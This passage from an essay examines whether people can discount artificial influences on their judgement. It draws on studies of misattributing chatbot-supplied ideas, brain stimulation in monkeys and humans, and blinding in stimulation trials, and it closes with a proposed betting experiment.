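Someone who discounts an idea today may trust it next week if she forgets where it came from. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (*The AI Memory Gap*, 2025) asked 184 people for ideas on problems such as plastic in the ocean, and then for a sentence about each idea. A chatbot supplied half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, participants said whether each idea had been their own and how confident they were.

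| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 85 |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% | 80 |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 79 |

When people had written up a chatbot's idea themselves, they were worse than chance at remembering whose idea it was, yet about as confident as in the other cases with AI help. They may have remembered who wrote the sentence and assumed that the idea had the same source. The ideas were only a few keywords long, and people would probably remember the source of an important decision better.

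Still, the result is worrying for anyone who relies on knowing an input's source. A person who puts a stimulated feeling into her own words, as patients did when they explained away their laughter, might later remember both the feeling and the explanation as her own. A log of when the device was active would help only if she checked it.

### Percepts, moods and the judgement behind them

How well discounting can work also depends on what the device changes. A person can disbelieve a percept, such as an evoked touch, while still experiencing it, so the formula applies fairly directly to percepts.

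The brain might also correct for a false percept without the person knowing, but experiments on monkeys give mixed results. The monkeys did the moving-dots task described earlier, but could sometimes choose a small, certain reward if they were unsure. The review *Playing the electric light orchestra* reports that stimulating the direction-tuned neurons biased the monkeys' choices without lowering their overall confidence. If the artificial signal had seemed suspicious to them, they would presumably have taken the certain reward more often.

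Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, used light to suppress such neurons instead. This also biased the monkeys' choices, but the bias wore off within tens of minutes, even though the light was still suppressing the neurons. Other parts of the brain had apparently stopped relying on them. In earlier data from one of the monkeys, the bias from electrical stimulation had stayed stable throughout each session. It had faded in an older study, however, so whether that bias lasts isn't settled. Fetsch and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the difference came from suppressing neurons rather than exciting them, or from using light rather than electricity.

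Incentives may also help a person discount artificial input. *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions* (Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues, 2015) found that stimulation shifted monkeys' choices less when a larger reward was available. This suggests that an artificial signal has less influence when more is at stake, though it doesn't show that the monkeys knew about the stimulation.

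A mood is a feeling rather than a claim, so a person who knows that it is artificial has nothing specific to disbelieve. She can discount each judgement that the mood affects, such as that a colleague is unfriendly, but she would have to know how friendly the colleague would have seemed on an ordinary day. Recognising the source may not weaken the feeling either. *Mourning and melancholia revisited* quotes a patient who felt the stimulation as electrical and said that it "makes me do things I don't want to do – I get mad". A person's most practical defence may be to put off decisions until the mood has passed.

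Stimulation can also affect the capacity a person would use to judge it. Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2015), in *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, applied magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex of people who were making visual judgements. The pulses made people less confident about some of their correct answers without changing how accurate their answers were. In the card game described earlier, short bursts from the stimulator made the players more cautious.

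Such changes undermine discounting because a person has to judge q herself. If stimulation made a woman more trusting, she would probably also think it less likely that the stimulation was misleading her, and so she would use the wrong value of q in the formula. Fleming's result shows that a device can alter one part of judgement without altering others, so she might still be able to reason about her situation. But it would be safer to rely on a friend, or on a rule she made while the device was off, such as never signing a contract within a day of stimulation.

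### Can people tell when the current is on?

In *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects*, Wahlstrom, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied eight patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients looked at pictures of objects and scenes, and the researchers passed a weak current through the amygdala for one second after half of the pictures. The next day, the patients were better at recognising objects that had been followed by stimulation, but not scenes.

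In a separate test, the researchers gave patients 10 real and 10 sham stimulations in random order and asked after each whether they had felt anything. The patients couldn't reliably tell the two apart. The patient who seemed to do best reported a sensation on 30% of the real trials and 10% of the sham ones. Nobody reported an emotional response during the memory task.

So a current can change what someone remembers without giving her any sign that it is on. If a device did this only while she looked at one of two brands of kettle, she might remember that brand better and have no reason to suspect the device. She couldn't estimate q from how she felt, so she would need information about the device. The woman with the adaptive implant for depression was in much the same position, since she couldn't feel its bursts.

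Stimulation from outside the head can be easier to detect, partly because people may feel it on their skin. But detection rates mean little without a sham group. In *Optimized multichannel 4 mA vs conventional transcranial direct current stimulation*, 19 of 20 patients who received a strong current through the scalp said they had received stimulation, compared with 12 of 20 who received a conventional current and 16 of 20 who received a sham.

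People can also get worse at detecting artificial stimulation. *Blinding integrity of dorsomedial prefrontal intermittent theta burst stimulation in depression* reports a trial of magnetic stimulation in which 74% of patients guessed correctly after the first session whether their treatment was real, but only 56% did after the last. Among those who received real stimulation, the figure fell from 72% to 44%. Some of them may have decided the treatment was a sham because they didn't feel better.

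*Blinding in tDCS Studies* examined memory experiments that applied weak currents to the scalp. The currents had much the same effect whether or not people later correctly identified which session was the sham. But people guessed only at the end, so they may not have known during the task. It also isn't clear how anyone would discount an improvement in their memory.

Trials of deep brain stimulation sometimes also ask patients to guess whether the stimulator is on. In the plan for one, *Deep brain stimulation of the ventral striatum/anterior limb of the internal capsule*, doctors turn the stimulator down to zero volts before the blinded phase, so that patients are less likely to recognise real stimulation from memory. The patients' guesses are then used to check that they don't know, because knowing could distort the results.

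### An experiment on correcting for stimulation

None of these trials tested whether an implant user who knows about the stimulation can correct for its effect. An experiment could test this with a betting game, since short bursts of stimulation have already changed people's bets.

Suppose a player normally bets an average of 60 chips, but only 50 when a burst makes her more cautious. The researchers tell her this and also tell her, truthfully, that the stimulator will be on in 10%, 50% or 90% of the next set of rounds. Neither she nor the person running the game knows which rounds those are.

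In the 90% set, a player who discounted perfectly would expect caution to lower her bets by 9 chips on average, so she would add 9 to every bet. She would then bet 59 with the stimulator on and 69 with it off. This 10-chip gap would shrink only if she could also feel the current. In another set, a light would show when the stimulator was on, and perfect discounting would bring all her bets to 60. If she bet 57 when the light was on, she would have corrected for 70% of the effect.

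The same players could read messages from an AI urging them to bet less, with warnings just as clear about the AI's instructions. The researchers could compare how much of each influence the players discounted, and test them again a week later without the light. Few people have suitable implants, but each could play hundreds of rounds.
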